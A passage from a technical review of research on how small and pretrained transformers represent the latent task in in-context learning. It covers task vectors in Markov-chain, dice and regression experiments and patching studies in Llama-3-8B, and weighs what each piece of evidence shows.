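However, this result used 50 prompts for each task. A vector extracted from one prompt did no better than guessing, whereas Hendel and colleagues extracted useful vectors from single prompts. Yang, Lin and colleagues point out that regression tasks can have almost identical weights, which makes them hard to tell apart from one prompt.

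Whether a vector formed at all depended on several features of the model and its training:

- **Prompt format.** Vectors formed only when each output directly followed its input. With an arrow token between them, four extraction methods all failed.
- **Depth.** In regression, vectors became weaker in deeper models. With eight layers, they were almost useless on all three types of task in the study, which also included sine functions and arithmetic on token numbers.
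- **Number of demonstrations.** In some regression models, the vector was clearest after about four demonstrations, shortly before performance stopped improving, and then faded.
- **Width.** Increasing the size of the residual stream from 64 to 256 numbers weakened the vectors in regression but strengthened them in the arithmetic task, which had only nine possible rules.

Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models learn to solve the regression directly from all the demonstrations, so they don't need to store an estimate of the task. In another experiment that supports this, they let each token attend only to the last three, five or seven positions, so the model had to carry forward what it had learned from earlier examples. The vectors then stayed stable as the prompt grew, though in-context performance was slightly worse.

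For the eight-layer models, too, the failure of a single vector is weak evidence about task inference. The experimenters knew that each prompt had one latent task, but nothing required the model to represent that task in one place.

### Does the vector encode a belief or a summary of the data?

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by Markov chains, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain has its own table of transition probabilities between ten symbols. The latent task is the chain that generated the sequence, and the number of chains in training, $K$, measures task diversity.

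When $K$ was large, the models learned a statistical induction head, which averages the symbols that followed every earlier occurrence of the current one. This head works on new chains and closely resembles the similarity vote, with zero weight for any position that doesn't match. The model estimates the relevant transition probabilities only when a prediction requires them and does not form a task vector.

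When $K$ was small, the models learned to recognize the chain instead. Gibson and colleagues traced this circuit by cutting connections one at a time:

1. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols as a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
2. The second layer's attention averages these vectors over the sequence.
3. The last perceptron combines the average with the current symbol to predict the next one.

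The average is the task vector:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

To test it, they replaced the task vector for a sequence from one chain with the vector for a sequence from another. The model then predicted the next symbol using the second chain's transition probabilities, but still started from the current symbol of the original sequence. Hendel and colleagues proposed this separation between task and query for language models.

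However, patching can't show what the vector encodes. The vector could hold a posterior, meaning the probability of each training chain given the sequence, or it could hold the sequence's transition frequencies, from which later layers work out the chain. The two are hard to separate because the frequencies can be used to identify the chain and can be roughly predicted from it.

Gibson and colleagues trained one linear decoder to identify the chain and another to recover the frequencies. For comparison, they built two sets of artificial vectors, one optimized for identifying the chain and one for recovering the frequencies. They then rescaled each decoder's loss:

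$$\tilde L = \frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{optimal}}}{L_{\text{cross}} - L_{\text{optimal}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss on the transformer's vectors, $L_{\text{optimal}}$ is the loss on artificial vectors optimized for the same information, and $L_{\text{cross}}$ is the loss on artificial vectors optimized for the other kind of information. If the three losses for identifying the chain were 1.3, 1.0 and 2.0, the score would be 0.3. A score below 1 means that the transformer's vector contains more of that information than we would expect from a vector optimized for the other kind.

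The score for frequencies was above 1 in every model. The score for the chain's identity was below 1 only when there were few enough chains relative to the model's width. In those models, the vector seems to encode a posterior. With more chains, neither score was below 1, so the test doesn't support either interpretation.

The comparison also wasn't completely even, because the decoder for identity used sequences from the training chains, while the decoder for frequencies used sequences from new ones. A vector that recorded frequencies well only for familiar chains would have scored badly on frequencies.

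The mathematics makes a posterior plausible, because averaging is almost all it takes to compute one. If all chains are equally likely at the start, and we ignore the first symbol, then

$$\log p(k \mid s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log T_k(s_{i-1}, s_i) + \text{constant}$$

where $T_k$ gives the transition probabilities of chain $k$. Suppose that the $k$-th entry of $\lambda$ is $\log T_k(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The average $\varphi_n$ then contains everything that the sequence reveals about which chain produced it, apart from the length $n$. Ten symbols form 100 possible pairs, so recording every frequency takes about 100 numbers, whereas a handful of chains needs only a handful of scores.

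The same mechanism can store frequencies when training rewards it. Gibson and colleagues built a simpler network with only the encoding, averaging and prediction steps. It generalized to new chains without an induction head when its task vector had about 100 numbers or more and its training included enough chains. A working task vector therefore doesn't imply that a model is choosing from a list of known tasks.

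### Mixtures of known tasks and a separate space for new ones

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* compares the states of small transformers with the exact posterior. The researchers used loaded dice, linear regression and Markov chains, with three training tasks in each experiment. They defined the task vector $\theta_k$ as the average state for task $k$ after a long sequence, minus the average over all tasks. They then tested whether a state halfway through a sequence has the form

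$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average at that position and $\nu_{s_t}$ represents the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ can't be negative and add up to one.

This formula fitted well at most layers and positions, and the weights closely followed the posterior as the sequence grew. It fitted less well in the late layers of the regression and Markov models, where the states mix the task with the current token. In the last two layers of the Markov model, it explained only 60% and 52% of the variation.

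The weights also affect the output. Replacing them with random weights moved the models' predictions towards those of the corresponding mixture of tasks. For Markov chains, the divergence from the mixture's predictions fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When the vectors were assigned to the wrong tasks, the divergence was still between 0.14 and 0.20, so the individual task vectors matter, not just the plane that contains them.

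This is much better evidence of belief than Xiong, Cai and colleagues could get from Llama-3 8B, because the true posterior is known. But it applies only to sequences that each come from one task. On prompts that mix tasks, a model trained on single-task sequences may count examples instead, as their small GPT-2 seemed to do.

A mixture of three known dice also can't describe every die. The three task vectors lie in a plane, while the probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five independent ways. To see how a model handles new tasks, the researchers trained more models on data in which three common tasks made up 90% and many rare tasks made up the rest. With enough rare tasks, the models could also solve new ones, and their states on these were nearly orthogonal to the plane of the common tasks.

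The researchers then removed either this plane or a separate set of directions they had chosen for its effect on rare tasks. The table shows how much of the benefit from context each removal destroyed. A figure above 100% means predictions became worse than those the model made before seeing any context.

| Data | Plane removed: common tasks | Plane removed: new tasks | Other directions removed: common tasks | Other directions removed: new tasks |
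|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% |
| Linear regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% |

Removing the same number of random directions eliminated only 2–3% of the benefit on new tasks. The model thus uses largely separate parts of its state for common tasks and new ones. The directions chosen for rare tasks were also the ones the model relied on for new tasks, which suggests that it handles a rare training task much like a new one.

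The directions for new tasks encode statistics of the context, such as how often each side of the die has come up or the ridge estimate of the regression weights. These statistics are also estimates of the latent task, since a die is fully described by the probabilities of its sides. A model that generalizes can therefore represent a task without having a stored vector for it.

### Why more tasks lead to generalization

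Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of training chains. Below about 94, their transformers learned to recognize chains and never developed the induction head. Above that, they first learned to generalize, but with enough further training they switched to recognizing the training chains. The time before this switch grew steeply with the number of chains. Gibson and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that above about 7,000 chains the models would never switch.

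The lower threshold arises because the two circuits compete during training. The one that predicts better early on comes to dominate the output, which leaves little error to train the other. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up recognition by giving the model the chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity, because the model has to store every chain's transition probabilities and retrieve the right ones.

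*Task Vector Geometry* instead attributes the change to the amount of data per task. The rare tasks shared a fixed 10% of the data, so adding more rare tasks left less data for each. When the researchers kept the data per task constant, the change disappeared over the range they could test. Making the model up to 16 times wider only delayed the change. The two explanations may apply to different stages. A model that rarely sees each task learns to recognize it slowly, so it could lose the race long before it runs out of capacity.

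### Making the model use a task variable

If inferring the latent task is the right solution, training a model to do so explicitly might improve it. Yang, Lin and colleagues added a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\ell\big(M(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M([z, x_{\text{test}}];\, \tau),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big)$$

The first term is the error on the next output after a prompt $P_i$ with $i$ demonstrations. The second is the error when the model receives only the placeholder $z$ and a new input $x_{\text{test}}$, with the state $\tau$ from the demonstrations inserted at a chosen layer. The model can reduce this second error only by encoding the task in $\tau$.

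With the added term, the vector in eight-layer models performed almost as well as the demonstrations when the chosen layer was in the middle or later. Ordinary in-context performance stayed about the same.

The models also performed as well or better on prompts unlike those in training. The gain was slight when a quadratic function replaced the linear one, but much larger when the task changed partway through the prompt. On sequences generated by probabilistic automata, the models were more robust to random labels in 4 of the 32 examples. Some of these gains may come from training on additional predictions. A control with the same number of additional predictions but no inserted vector would show how much the vector contributes.

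*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers generally did no better when they had to summarize the task before predicting. In the modified models, information from the demonstrations could reach the prediction only through a bottleneck, which ruled out shortcuts such as comparing the query directly with each example. Across a range of tasks, these models performed much like standard transformers, and they were generally no better on data unlike their training data.

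The bottleneck did learn to extract the task variables, but the model then struggled to use them for robust predictions. A network that has learned to apply weights over a limited range of inputs can fail outside that range even if it has inferred the weights correctly.

The added loss of Yang, Lin and colleagues encourages the model to form a task vector but still lets it consult the demonstrations directly, while the bottleneck prevents this. The tests of generalization also differed. Yang, Lin and colleagues cite work by Kobayashi and colleagues in which a bottleneck did help models handle new combinations of familiar components. An explicit task variable can therefore help with some kinds of new task, but Mittal and colleagues' results contradict the idea that failing to infer the task is the main obstacle to generalization.

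### What carries over to language models

Small and pretrained models differ most clearly in where they store the task. Hendel and colleagues found it at the arrow in pretrained models. Yang, Lin and colleagues found that their small models stored it at the demonstrated outputs and formed no vector when the prompt had arrows. They suggest that language models have learned from ordinary text what an arrow means. But the difference may be smaller than it appears, since Bakalova and colleagues found that the last token in Gemma-2 collects the relation from the demonstrated outputs.

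The geometry of known tasks seems to carry over better to pretrained models. *Task Vector Geometry* also examined word tasks, such as antonyms and translation, in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. With more demonstrations, the models' states moved towards the vector for the right task. When the prompts added an unnatural change to the words, the states were nearly orthogonal to the plane of the original tasks. Gemma-3-4B was an exception to the overall pattern.

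The same study gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas. The weight on the right persona rose from one third to 0.95, much as a posterior would. But nobody can calculate the true posterior for this model, and the researchers did not intervene on its states. Near-orthogonality is also weak evidence without an intervention, because almost any direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly orthogonal to a given plane.

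Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) intervened on a language model in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. In their theory of linear regression, tasks vary in only $r$ of the input's $d$ dimensions. They prove that, under certain conditions, the main error in estimating the task depends on $r$ rather than $d$. This led them to look for a small subspace that carries the task in Llama-3-8B.

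They used 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, with 12 demonstrations per prompt. At layer 30, they found 68 to 73 directions, out of 4,096, that accounted for nearly all of the covariance between the model's states and a set of target values. They then copied parts of the state from a working prompt into a corrupted prompt with the same query:

| Part of the state copied | Accuracy |
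|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| The 73 chosen directions | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 directions | 40.0% |
| The entire state | 65.5% |

The model's accuracy with the working prompt was 66.0%, so the chosen directions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. When Tang and colleagues copied these directions from a prompt for a different relation, the model gave that relation's answer 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random directions.

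This shows that a small part of the state can control the answer, but that part may contain the answer itself. The working and corrupted prompts had the same query, and by layer 30 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, a state from a prompt about the capital of France may already encode "Paris". Swapping relations has the same problem if both prompts concern the same entity. The size of the subspace also suggests that it encodes more than the relation, because one fixed vector for each of 34 relations would span at most 34 dimensions. Using a different query in the working prompt, as Hendel and colleagues did, would separate the task from the answer.

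Whether the theory of task vectors holds also depends on the kind of sequence. In the dice, regression and Markov experiments, the latent task and the current token are enough to predict the next token. *Task Vector Geometry* includes a counterexample in which the task is a hidden string of balanced brackets, scattered among random tokens. To continue the string, the model has to track its position in it. The model's states encoded the entire sequence of brackets so far, rather than clustering around one vector per task. Many language tasks, such as reversing a list or giving an answer in several parts, also require the model to track its progress, and a single task vector often fails on these tasks in pretrained models.
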